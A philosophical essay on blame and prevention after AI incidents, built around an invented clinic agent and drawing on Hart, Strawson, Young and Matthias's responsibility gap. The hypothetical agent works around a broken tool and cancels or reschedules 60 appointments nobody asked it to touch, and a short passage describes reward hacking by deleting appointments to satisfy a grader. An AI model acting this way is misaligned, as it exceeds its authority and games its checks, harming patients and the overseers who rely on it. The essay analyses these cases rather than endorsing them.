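# Blame and Prevention in AI Incident Analysis: Backward-Looking and Forward-Looking Responsibility

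## What do backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility mean?

Backward-looking responsibility is responsibility for something that has happened, and it can justify blame, a duty to explain or a duty to compensate. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent a future outcome, regardless of who caused the past harm. Investigators in aviation, medicine and software have long disagreed about which of the two to look for after an accident. The same disagreement now arises over AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm, or could have caused harm by taking a dangerous or unauthorised action.

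In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI agent, a program that can act through other software, to manage its appointments. The agent loses access to its calendar tool and has no instructions for that situation. It finds another way to reach the appointment records and, in the process, cancels 60 appointments. It could cancel them because the engineer who set it up had used a standard template that included deletion rights. A manager had skipped a review of the setup to meet a deadline, and an on-call worker had dismissed an alert about the agent's activity.

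### Who is at fault, and who must now do what

The manager looks worst. The manager knew about the review and chose the deadline over it. The engineer used the template that engineers at the clinic normally use, so it is hard to find much fault there, unless the template came with a warning. The on-call worker could go either way. If the alert was the fortieth of the shift and the other thirty-nine were false, dismissing it was an understandable mistake; if alerts were rare, less so. (Whether any of them should be punished is a further matter, which some workplaces settle with a just culture, a rule that protects people who report honest mistakes and reserves sanctions for recklessness or intent.)

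Forward-looking responsibility concerns who has to do something. Whoever maintains the template must remove deletion rights from it, though they may never have heard of the scheduling agent. Reception will probably have to ring 60 patients. Someone senior to the manager must decide whether a deadline can ever override a review. None of these people is at fault. If the manager resigns the next morning, the manager is still at fault, but the duty to hold reviews passes to a successor who has done nothing wrong.

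The two questions can have different answers, and being at fault is only one reason someone might have a duty. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, list three considerations that can oblige someone to take on a new responsibility: how serious and urgent the situation is, how far that person has or could acquire a unique ability to deal with it, and how the person is connected to the problem. Being to blame is one such connection, as is having authority over the area. They think that having caused the problem is probably not enough by itself.

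### Hart's four senses of "responsible"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "responsibility" itself, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated into four senses. He illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain. Boxer (2014) analyses the story phrase by phrase in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (role). He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (cause), although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible (also cause, since a storm cannot be legally liable). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions (capacity), and a court found him criminally responsible for negligence (liability).

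| Hart's sense | Meaning | In the clinic | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Having duties that come with a position or task | The manager's job included the review | Duties to prevent harm |
| Causal | Having helped to bring something about | The deletion rights, the tool fault and the workaround all did | Nothing yet about fault |
| Liability | Being open to blame, a penalty or a claim for compensation | The manager may deserve blame; the clinic may owe patients money | Blame and liability |
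| Capacity | Being able to grasp reasons and control one's conduct | The staff have it | Whether blame makes sense at all |

Duties to prevent harm belong mostly with role-responsibility. Hart used "role" loosely. Pulman's collection records that, in his sense, two friends on a mountain have roles if they agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, so a worker covering one on-call shift certainly has one. Van de Poel and Sand borrow the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of what such a duty requires, which is that a responsible person must "see to it" that something comes about. That means satisfying oneself that some process will produce the result, checking from time to time that the process still works, and changing it when it doesn't. The director of a bus company, for example, has to hire qualified drivers and have the vehicles inspected. A director who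 does so has done what the role required, even if a freak storm then wrecks a bus. The clinic manager had therefore already failed in a duty on the day of the skipped review, and would have failed even if the agent had never cancelled anything.

The manager's forward-looking duty also connects the two kinds of responsibility, because breaching it is now a ground for backward-looking blame. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, adds that neglecting a role can make a person morally or legally responsible for the results, which can in turn create further duties. Some philosophers connect the two more closely and justify blame itself by the good it does afterwards, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces through the twentieth century.

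Hart's liability sense covers both blame and liability in the narrower legal sense, which are better kept apart. To blame an agent is to hold it at fault for a wrong, whether in judgement, attitude or sanction. Legal liability is a duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives two examples of liability without blame. A customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop may owe the owner something, and a car-hire contract can make a driver pay towards repairs after an accident that was someone else's fault. The clinic could likewise owe its patients compensation even if every member of staff had a good excuse.

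Blame presupposes capacity. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) describes Hart's conditions for capacity as the ability to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the ability to direct one's own behaviour. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) applies Hart's scheme to AI systems and argues that they can bear neither moral nor legal responsibility. It reasons that they are not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act otherwise, and that no legal system treats them as legal persons. On that view, the scheduling agent can only be a cause of the cancellations.

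### Causing, answering and being to blame

Porter and colleagues suggest a test for causation that is easy to meet, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it.

The NESS test can identify causes that we would miss if we asked only whether the harm would have happened anyway. In a case that van de Poel and Sand discuss, three people, unaware of each other, each pour a dose of some substance into a lake, and any two doses are enough to poison it. The lake would still be poisoned if any one person had not poured a dose, so asking only that question would clear all three. Under the NESS test, each dose counts as a cause because it is a necessary part of a pair that is sufficient to poison the lake.

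In the clinic case, the deletion rights clearly pass the test. Combined with the tool fault and the workaround, they were enough to cause the cancellations, and the other two would not have been enough without them. The skipped review is harder to judge. If reviewers always approve the standard template, holding the review would have changed nothing, and the manager is at fault for something that did not help cause this harm. An inquiry that started with the worst behaviour would miss this.

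Answerability lies between causing harm and being to blame for it. People are answerable when others can properly ask them to explain their conduct, whether or not they are at fault. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines a driver who has damaged a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame the driver straight away, but can expect an explanation and can criticise a driver who leaves without giving one. The explanation may excuse the driver, for example if a child ran into the road or the steering failed. If the driver swerved to avoid a snail, the neighbour may believe the explanation and still blame the driver. Duff thinks that people must answer in this way even for accidents. By that standard, all three clinic workers, including the engineer, owe an account of what they did.

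For Duff, the demand for an explanation carries a presumption of blame, which a good answer removes. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) takes up a complaint by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and argues that accounts like Hart's focus too much on blame, when people often ask "why did you do it?" because they want to understand. An investigator at the clinic may ask what the alert looked like on the screen, and how many others there were, for the same reason. But the on-call worker can't easily tell whether a question is a request for understanding or carries a presumption of blame, and a worker who suspects blame has a reason to be vague.

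*Varieties of responsibility*, a paper on the duties of innovators, treats it as evident that blame for product failures makes people less willing to learn about defects. "Evident" is a strong word for an empirical claim, but the worry is common enough to have changed official vocabulary. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England has advised people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because of its association with blame and liability. They think the worry is overstated as long as everyone remembers that causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for being to blame for it. The distinction is logically correct, but it may not reassure a nervous witness.

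Witnesses have some reason to be nervous. Porter and colleagues also describe how the human nearest to an automated system tends to get blamed for its failures. When an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. In the clinic, the nearest human is the on-call worker, who could be blamed in the same way.

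### Models, agents and incident reports

The clinic's agent runs on a language model, a program that produces text, including commands to other software. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the model on a lot of text, and then often train it by reward. In reward training, the model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, without anyone writing that behaviour down as rules.

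Training of this kind strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Sometimes a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a grader checks only that a calendar has no clashes, the model can earn full marks by deleting the appointments.

A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it run in a loop. The model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then writes the next command. Before release, developers usually try an agent out in a test environment, a computer setup with practice tasks that is supposed to keep the agent away from real systems. The record of everything the agent read, wrote and did is its transcript. Many transcripts include a chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. The chain of thought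 can be very informative, but it is more text from the same model and may leave out what actually led the model to act.

After an incident, an organisation may write a post-incident report, which software engineers call a postmortem. A full report has a timeline, a description of the harm, a list of causes and a list of corrective actions, ideally with a name and a date beside each action. When the incident involves AI, it is awkward to classify the causes as operational failures or misalignment. An operational failure is a fault in the setup around a model, such as a misconfigured test environment. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. The clinic's deletion rights are an operational failure. A tendency to push on past a broken tool, regardless of the harm to patients, might be misalignment. One incident can involve both, but fixing the operational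 failure means changing the template, while fixing the misalignment means changing the model's training.

### What would count as a better fix

With a week to respond, the clinic could spend its time establishing who fell short or establishing what would stop a repeat. It will probably do some of each. Still, the emphasis affects which questions people ask and what they admit, and the practical question is whether looking for fault or looking for prevention leads to better fixes. "Better" needs a definition that doesn't settle the matter in advance. Four tests seem reasonable:

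1. The fix addresses a cause that investigators showed to have operated in this incident.
2. The fix does not depend on vigilance, that is, on people remembering or trying harder.
3. Someone checks afterwards that the fix works.
4. The people harmed receive an explanation and repair.

Suppose the clinic reprimands the on-call worker and emails everyone a reminder to read alerts carefully. The dismissed alert may well have been a real cause, but this corrective action is weak because it relies entirely on vigilance. Removing deletion rights from the template is a strong corrective action because it changes the system and works even when a worker is tired. Someone must still check the agents set up from the old template, as Goodin's account of seeing to it requires, because they may still have those rights. None of these steps helps the 60 patients, who need new appointments and an honest account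 of what went wrong, including the skipped review.

The tests favour different sides in different places, but neither side wins by definition. Ruling out vigilance as a remedy favours people who look for prevention, because an inquiry into fault ends with a person, and the obvious remedy is for that person to be more careful. Requiring explanation and repair favours people who look backwards, because a clinic could make its software perfectly safe without calling any patients. Still, blaming the manager might lead the clinic to block any launch that lacks a signed review, which is a strong fix if the review would have caught the deletion rights. And people running an inquiry focused on prevention can make thirty recommendations about conditions that played no part in the incident, then never check whether anyone carried them out.

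## Can responsibility be only about preventing the next harm?

Someone who cares only about prevention might still want to blame the clinic manager, because a manager who expects blame is less likely to skip the next review. Some philosophers have argued that blame has no other purpose. On their view, calling the manager responsible for the cancelled appointments just means that blame could usefully influence the manager. If they are right, backward-looking responsibility is a tool for prevention, and whether to use it depends only on how well it prevents harm.

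### Blame as a way of changing behaviour

Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, gave this view its best-known early form in *Problems of Ethics*, published in German in 1930. He wanted to dispel the old worry that nobody can be responsible for anything if every choice has causes that go back before the person was born. According to Bonicalzi's *Free Will* (2024), Schlick thought this worry confused two kinds of law. A tax law compels people who would rather keep their money, while a law of nature only describes what happens. The laws of psychology no more force people to act against their wishes than the laws of astronomy force the planets to move. He concluded that people are free, in the sense that matters for responsibility, whenever nothing stops them from acting on their own desires.

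Schlick then argued that when we ask who was responsible, we want to know whom to punish. He thought it close to barbaric to add the offender's pain to the victim's for revenge, so he treated punishment as a kind of education. It gives the offender a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to try it. For Schlick, the responsible person is the one whose motives punishment has to change. If a robber makes a cashier open a safe at gunpoint, the robber is responsible, because threatening cashiers with punishment does nothing to prevent robberies. The robber's great-grandfather isn't responsible, even if the family's bad habits began with him, because nobody can measure his contribution or influence him now.

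Smart (1961), in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*, defended a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. J. C. Smart thought that blaming people means judging their behaviour to be bad and adding that they would have behaved differently if they had had a motive to. Any penalty that follows is there to supply the motive. Schlick's and Smart's shared argument goes roughly like this:

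1. Making people suffer for a past wrong does no good in itself.
2. Only the good that blame and punishment do can justify the pain they cause.
3. They do good by giving the wrongdoer, and anyone watching, a motive to act better.
4. So we should blame people when, and only when, doing so can improve someone's motives, and to be responsible is simply to be the right target.

The argument explains some excuses well. Blaming people for what they did under compulsion has little point, because no motive we could give them would have made a difference. But step 4 has some strange results, and *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (Campbell, 1951) gives several. A dog that steals its owner's chops will probably steal fewer if the owner punishes it, yet nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible. Historians hold people responsible who died centuries ago, although blame can no longer improve those people's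 motives. We make allowances for criminals who had a terrible childhood, although there is no reason to think that punishment influences them any less than it influences others. And we might want to deter a sincere but muddle-headed person whose sense of duty endangers the public, without thinking that person wicked.

Bonicalzi thinks that Campbell's criticism takes Schlick too literally. On this reading, it mattered to Schlick that one could in theory identify the person in whom the causes of the act came together, even if nobody can now do anything to that person. Campbell had considered a reply of this sort and doubted that Schlick could accept it, since Schlick thought responsibility mattered because it helps control future conduct. Campbell seems right, because blame that could only in theory have an effect doesn't prevent anything.

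Schlick could say instead that blaming the dead influences the living, as it no doubt sometimes does. But then the dead person's guilt would no longer matter, because a false accusation would deter people just as well if everyone believed it. This is the most serious problem for the view, and it also applies to blaming the living. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a concern for good outcomes can, in exceptional cases, give us grounds to treat people as blameworthy when we know they are innocent. For example, a clinic could frighten its managers into holding reviews by publicly punishing a manager who had always held them.

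Schlick might answer most of Campbell's examples by proposing that we change how we use the word "responsible". He would then have to give up his claim to describe what we already mean by it, which may not be much of a loss. But changing how we use the word would not help the innocent manager.

### Strawson's objection

The most influential reply was P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson used "optimists" for people who, like Schlick, thought blame could be justified even if everything we do has prior causes, and "pessimists" for those who thought it couldn't. He wanted to reconcile the two sides, and thought both had overlooked what it is like to be on the receiving end of someone else's behaviour.

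If someone steps on your hand, it may hurt just as much if they were trying to help you as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Strawson thought that resentment is a response to other people's ill will or indifference toward us. Indignation is the same response on someone else's behalf, and guilt is the same response directed at ourselves. All three rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

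This explains why some excuses work. If the person who trod on your hand had been pushed, or hadn't seen it, the injury showed no lack of goodwill, and you have nothing to resent. You still regard them as a responsible person. Strawson contrasted these excuses with pleas such as "he's only a child", which lead us to stop making the usual demand of the person. We then take what he called the objective attitude, and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. We can negotiate with someone we see this way, but Strawson thought we could only pretend to quarrel or reason with them.

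His complaint against the optimists was that they described all blame as if we took the objective attitude to everybody. He had his pessimist say that the usefulness of blame is "not even the right sort of basis" for it, and although he rejected the pessimist's views about free will, he thought this complaint was justified. It can be set out in four steps:

1. To blame someone is, at least in part, to resent or condemn the ill will or disregard that they showed.
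2. Whether that response is appropriate depends on what they did and on the attitude behind it.
3. The good that blaming them would do has no bearing on either.
4. So usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for blame, and anyone who acts on it alone is managing a person and not blaming them.

If someone offers you £100 to believe that it is raining, you have a reason to want the belief but no more evidence of rain than before. Similarly, the clinic might benefit if everyone blamed the manager, but that benefit is not evidence that the manager was at fault.

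The strength of the objection depends on which part of blame is at issue. It is very strong against judging someone at fault because the judgement would be useful, since usefulness doesn't affect whether the judgement is true. It is much weaker against choosing sanctions for their effects. An employer who considers the effects before dismissing someone isn't making a mistake by doing so, and Strawson agreed that we may have good reason to drop or change a practice if it turns out not to work as we believed. Resentment is in between, because we can't decide to feel it on the grounds that it would be useful, but we can sometimes decide to let it go.

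Strawson's argument is weakest where he says that no further justification is needed. He thought that the framework of resentment, gratitude and guilt comes with human society, and that it makes no sense to ask for a reason to have it because we couldn't give it up. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, a book about the lecture, questions whether we are entitled to stop there. Even if people can't stop resenting each other altogether, they can do it more or less. Strawson himself said that we can take the objective attitude to normal adults for a while, as an aid to policy or as a rest from "the strains of involvement". So his argument doesn't show that the people running an inquiry at the clinic couldn't set blame aside for a month.

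He added that if we could choose whether to keep these attitudes, it would be rational to decide by weighing what human life would gain and lose. That standard is surprisingly forward-looking for someone known as a major critic of forward-looking theories.

### Justifying the practice and not each act

Some later philosophers have suggested that blame may follow backward-looking rules in each case, while the reason for having those rules is forward-looking. Football penalties work this way. A referee gives a penalty for a foul that a player has already committed, but penalties exist because they make for a better game. A referee who gave one whenever it would improve the match would be doing the job badly.

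Manuel Vargas develops a theory of this kind, the agency cultivation model, in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He thinks that holding each other responsible helps people become, and remain, the sort of people who notice moral considerations and act on them, which is a broader good than deterring particular acts. A child may at first share toys only because a parent will be cross otherwise. Later the child shares them even when nobody is looking, having come to care about other children's feelings.

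Strawson had similarly observed that parents treat young children as partly responsible before they really are, and that in this way "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". McGeer (2014) even reads Strawson as a consequentialist, meaning someone who justifies practices by their results. She finds three lines of defence in the lecture that support one another: our natural commitment to these attitudes, the way we use them in everyday life, and the good they do. Strawson's last paragraph gives the consequentialist reading some support, since it says that the optimist's view is right if we modify it radically enough. *Optimism About Moral Responsibility* likewise points out that Strawson's stated view was only that the optimist's story has a gap where the reactive attitudes should be.

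Strawson also thought that we can't understand how blame works on people unless we remember that it expresses what we really feel. A worker who suspects that the boss's anger is a management technique will learn how to handle the boss. One who thinks that the boss is really angry on behalf of 60 patients may learn that the patients matter. If so, blame often works best when the person blaming isn't thinking about its effects, and a defender of the practice can argue as follows:

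1. The ability to notice moral considerations and act on them is valuable, and people need help from others to develop and keep it.
2. They get that help from a practice in which people sincerely blame one another for wrongs they have already done.
3. We have good reason to keep a practice that does this, unless something else would do it better or at a lower cost.
4. So we have good reason to keep the practice, and its backward-looking rules should decide who is to blame in each case.

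This avoids Schlick's worst problems. The dog doesn't count as responsible because it can't grasp moral considerations at all. The practice also forbids blaming a manager known to be innocent and allows historians to blame the dead, since blame under its rules depends only on what people did.

It is hard to justify a particular act of blame by the results of the general practice. Suppose everyone agrees that blaming this manager, this time, will do nothing for anyone's moral development. Someone who values the practice for its results then seems to have no reason to follow its rules. Smart, in his work on utilitarianism, called following them anyway "rule worship". Vargas can reply that the practice would break down if people kept stopping to calculate. That is probably true, but it isn't the reason the patients would give for being angry. Vargas accepts some departure from ordinary thinking,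 and a review of *Building Better Beings* quotes him as calling his approach revisionism because what we ought to think about responsibility conflicts with some of what we do think.

The goal may also permit too much. A pill that made people more considerate would serve it at least as well as blame does. Vargas would need a separate principle to rule out forcing people to take the pill, and Schlick could have adopted the same principle.

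Step 2 is a large empirical claim. Nobody has compared a society that blames people with an otherwise similar one that doesn't. It is easier to see how the claim might fail in a single workplace, where people who expect blame may learn to hide their mistakes.

### Keeping the aims and dropping desert

Derk Pereboom doesn't try to rescue everything. He thinks that we should give up the idea that wrongdoers deserve blame, and asks how much of our practice we could keep without it. His answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, is that blame can still protect potential victims, help people to be reconciled, and contribute to what he calls moral formation, that is, to someone's becoming a better person. His reasoning is roughly this:

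1. People could deserve blame, simply because of what they did, only if they had a kind of control over their actions that nobody has.
2. So nobody deserves blame in that sense.
3. Someone who has done wrong may still be a danger to others, may have damaged relationships, and may need to change.
4. These are good reasons to confront wrongdoers, to ask them to explain themselves and sometimes to restrain them.
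5. So we can go on doing much of what we do when we blame people, without claiming that they deserve it.

A colleague with Pereboom's views could still say to the clinic manager, "You knew about the review, you skipped it, and patients lost their appointments. What are you going to do about it?" The colleague would not want the manager to suffer. On this view, if the manager felt bad for a week and then started holding reviews properly, only the reviews would be worth having.

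Most of the controversy is about step 1. Schlick would have denied it because he thought freedom from compulsion was enough for responsibility, and Strawson because he thought our ordinary attitudes don't depend on any theory about the causes of action. But even people who accept step 1 face a problem, because desert also protects the innocent from punishment and the guilty from excessive punishment. Pereboom therefore needs other limits. He compares confining dangerous criminals to quarantining people with a deadly disease, which we may do only for as long as necessary and in decent conditions. Those limits would rule out a lot of cruelty. But people in quarantine haven't done anything wrong, so the analogy seems to allow us to lock up dangerous people before they have done anything wrong either.

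His second aim, reconciliation, is also partly backward-looking. To reconcile with the patients, the manager has to admit truthfully to having skipped the review. So Pereboom still needs to find out who did what, and whether they had an excuse. In the terms used here, he keeps answerability and the judgement that someone was at fault, and drops only the idea that they deserve to suffer for it.

### Young's duties without fault

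Schlick and Pereboom both asked what to do about people who have done wrong. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was more interested in harms for which there may be no wrongdoer. *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, begins with Sandy, an invented single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy can't afford anything near her job, so she buys a car to look further away. She finds a small flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. She and her children may end up homeless, although everyone she dealt with was reasonably decent and followed the rules.

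Young thought it would be a mistake to look for a culprit in this story. Sandy's position is unjust, but it results from many people pursuing ordinary goals in a housing market that leaves some families exposed. In Young's social connection model, everyone whose ordinary actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a duty to help change it. They have this duty because they take part, whether or not they are at fault. The duty is to act with others, because no tenant, landlord or planner can change a housing market alone.

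Young thought blame was sometimes appropriate. If Sandy's landlord had broken the law, she would have supported taking the landlord to court. But she objected to blaming people for the structure itself, because she thought this makes them defensive and lets everyone else feel that the problem isn't theirs.

A duty shared by almost everyone can easily go undone, so Young gave four grounds for working out who should do what. Her main example was sweatshops in the clothing industry.

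| Ground | Who has more reason to act | In the clothing industry |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Those with more influence over the process | Large brands and retailers |
| Privilege | Those who benefit and can afford to change | Better-off shoppers |
| Interest | Those with the most to gain from change | The garment workers themselves |
| Collective ability | Those who already belong to organised groups | Unions, churches, student groups |

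The third ground has made some readers uncomfortable because it gives victims a share of the work. Young included them because they know most about the problem, and outsiders who act without them often get it wrong. A more practical problem is that the four grounds help people decide where to direct their efforts, but not how much effort is enough. A student who has signed one petition and a student who has spent a year organising may both think they have done their share.

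### When a neglected duty becomes a fault

This matters because Young also held that people who neglect such duties are open to criticism but not to blame. Martha Nussbaum, who admired the book and wrote its foreword, thought that this couldn't be right. Her objection is short:

1. If people have a duty to do something, they can fail to do it.
2. Once the time for doing it has passed, the failure is in the past.
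3. People who failed without a good excuse are at fault for having failed.
4. So a forward-looking duty, when someone neglects it for long enough, becomes a ground for blame.

If step 4 were false, people could put off their duties forever. Each year they would have a new duty to help change the housing market, and their failure to act the year before would no longer count against them.

Young could reply that her duties have no deadline and no fixed size, so it is hard to say that a particular person has failed by a particular date. Someone who ignored housing last year may have been working against sweatshops. This is a fair reply for borderline cases, but it doesn't excuse a person who has had the power to act for twenty years and has done nothing. It is also unclear how criticism still differs from blame. Telling people, even calmly, that they should have acted, could have acted and had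 no excuse already means holding them at fault.

Nussbaum's objection concerns what happens after people acquire the duty. In *Responsibility for Structural Injustice* (2021), Robert Goodin and Christian Barry defend backward-looking responsibility for the injustice itself. A good reason to agree with them is that prevention does nothing about losses that have already happened. If the city reforms its housing market next year, Sandy will still have lost her home this year. Somebody has to bear that loss, and under a purely forward-looking rule it is Sandy. People who contributed to her loss or profited from it seem better candidates, even if they did nothing very wrong, since people can owe compensation without being to blame. The main difficulty is measuring contributions. When thousands of people have each made a tiny difference to a city's rents, it may be impossible to say what any one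 of them owes, which is much of the reason Young looked for a different basis for responsibility.

Ibo van de Poel's 2011 chapter *The Relation Between Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility* gives the most useful account of how the two kinds of responsibility fit together, and it reduces neither to the other. Forward-looking responsibility leads to backward-looking responsibility when someone fails in a duty, as the manager did by skipping the review. But failure alone isn't enough for blame. A manager who had been in hospital that week would have a good excuse. The usual conditions must also hold, such as having the capacity to act responsibly (one of Hart's senses of "responsibility") and being able to foresee that skipping reviews is risky.

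Conversely, someone who is to blame for a harm usually acquires new duties because of it, such as to apologise, explain what happened and help put things right. If the manager promises the patients an explanation and never sends one, the manager may be to blame for this second failure even if there turns out to be an excuse for the first.

Van de Poel's account, however, bases blame on a failure to meet a duty, so it can't blame anyone for a harm that nobody had a duty to prevent. This is one way philosophers arrive at a "responsibility gap", a harm for which nobody is properly to blame. Young's model works best in these cases because it can give people duties without first finding a failure.

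So a purely forward-looking account is stable if it only explains why we should have a practice of blame. Vargas's theory is of this kind, and whether it succeeds depends on the evidence about what blame does to people. Such an account isn't stable as a guide to judging particular people. It has to give people duties, since otherwise nobody would prevent anything, and we can't take those duties seriously if we refuse to notice when someone has failed in them. A clinic that followed it strictly could tell the manager to hold every review from now on, but could never say afterwards that the manager had missed one.

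Noticing a failure doesn't settle how to respond, however, and it is reasonable to choose a response based on its likely effects. The clinic could conclude that the manager was at fault, admit this to the patients, and still decide not to punish the manager because doing so would make the next on-call worker afraid to speak up.

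## Who is responsible when a model does something nobody told it to do?

It was easy to blame the clinic's manager, who had skipped a review. Suppose instead that the manager held the review, the engineer removed the deletion rights, and the on-call worker read every alert. The agent loses its calendar tool anyway and finds another way into the appointment records. It can't delete anything, but it can still change dates, so it moves 60 appointments to the year 2087. Nobody told it to do that, and nobody at the clinic had imagined it might. The patients are no better off than in the first case, but it is much harder to say who is at fault.

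### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would make such cases more and more common. With ordinary machines, he thought, responsibility goes to whoever has control. People who use a machine as the manual says accept responsibility for what it does, and if it does something the manual doesn't allow for, we hold the manufacturer responsible. If you burn your house down with a candle, that is your fault. If the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's, because nobody expects candles to explode. Learning machines don't fit either rule:

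1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. What a learning machine does depends partly on what it has learned, which its designers didn't write and often can't inspect directly.
3. If it goes on learning after its release, its behaviour also depends on people and places that its designers never saw.
4. So it will do some things that neither its designers nor its users could have predicted or prevented.
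5. It would be unfair to blame any of them for those things, and there is nobody else to blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but can't predict what the lift will do on a particular morning. Because the lift learns by trial and error, its designers have to let it make errors. Matthias didn't think society could do without such machines, and concluded that people would have to find a way to deal with the gap in both morality and law.

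Step 3 applies better to lifts than to language models, whose weights usually stay the same after release. But the argument works without step 3, because a language model responds to whatever it reads, and nobody can check in advance everything that an agent might read.

### Foreseeing the class but not the instance

Step 4 is more doubtful. Developers may not have predicted what an agent did on a particular day, but they often knew that agents do that sort of thing. Matthias's own argument implies this, since designers who have to permit errors must know that there will be some. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer who didn't warn buyers properly might be responsible for selling the lifts. He sets this aside as a different point, but it may be the main one for anyone investigating an incident.

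How much this helps depends on how narrowly people foresaw the problem, and a reasonable test is whether the class of problem they foresaw was narrow enough to suggest a precaution. "An agent that loses a tool may find a harmful way round" suggests limiting how many appointments the agent can change before it has to ask someone, while "something might go wrong" is true of every machine and suggests no particular precaution. Developers who foresaw a narrow enough class and skipped a practical precaution are at fault for skipping it, even if they had never thought of 2087. If they took the precaution and the harm happened anyway, Matthias may be right that nobody is to blame.

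Matthias also dismissed statistical foresight. He wrote that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. That dismissal seems hasty. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate and kept using it to deny care, counting on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. If the allegation is true, UnitedHealth's inability to predict which patients the algorithm would get wrong would be no excuse.

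Historical evidence also suggests that unforeseeable accidents are rarer than they seem. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger look like freak accidents until a close examination shows that people knew about the hazard and didn't act. They also describe a harder case, a model that American healthcare providers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. It used the past cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers had worried explicitly about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure would produce it. Whether that was their fault depends on how easily they could have found the problem, and comparing the model's scores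 with patients' actual health for each race doesn't sound very difficult.

### Many hands

An older problem can leave nobody to blame even when every machine involved is predictable. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to find one who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s. The machine did not use machine learning, and Kroll and colleagues attribute the failure to act on early incidents to overconfidence in its design and to poor risk assessment by operators and regulators.

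Matthias's gap could arise even if one person had designed, built and operated the lift. The problem of many hands is one of organisation, because the people involved had enough knowledge and control between them but no one person had enough of either. Giving one person the duty and authority to look at the whole system may therefore solve a problem of many hands, but it won't make a learning machine predictable.

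The clinic may have both problems. The model's developer knew that agents sometimes push past obstacles, the engineer knew that this agent could change dates, and the company that made the calendar knew that it accepted any date. Anyone who had known all three might well have foreseen the trouble. So besides establishing that "the developers" foresaw this class of behaviour, an investigator has to ask who knew which part and whose job it was to put the parts together.

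### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which no one can fairly be blamed. The other three are gaps in moral accountability and public accountability, which are both forms of answerability, and in active responsibility, which is forward-looking.

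| Gap | What is missing | Example | Does foreseeing the class help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is fairly to blame | A crash that nobody involved could have predicted or prevented | Often, because the decision to release the system may be at fault |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis made with AI | Not much, since knowing that errors happen doesn't explain this one |
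| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A contractor who can't or won't say why its software made mistakes over welfare benefits | Not much, but officials could have demanded access beforehand |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A manager who looks only at the technical benefits | Only if someone acts on it |

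Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's answer to Matthias on blame is close to the argument about classes. A manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on the road, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, can be to blame for what follows. They are more hesitant to blame the engineers, who have less say in such decisions. They also doubt that making AI systems easier to explain would be enough. A few experts might work out after a crash why the software acted as it did, but that doesn't show that anyone could have known beforehand.

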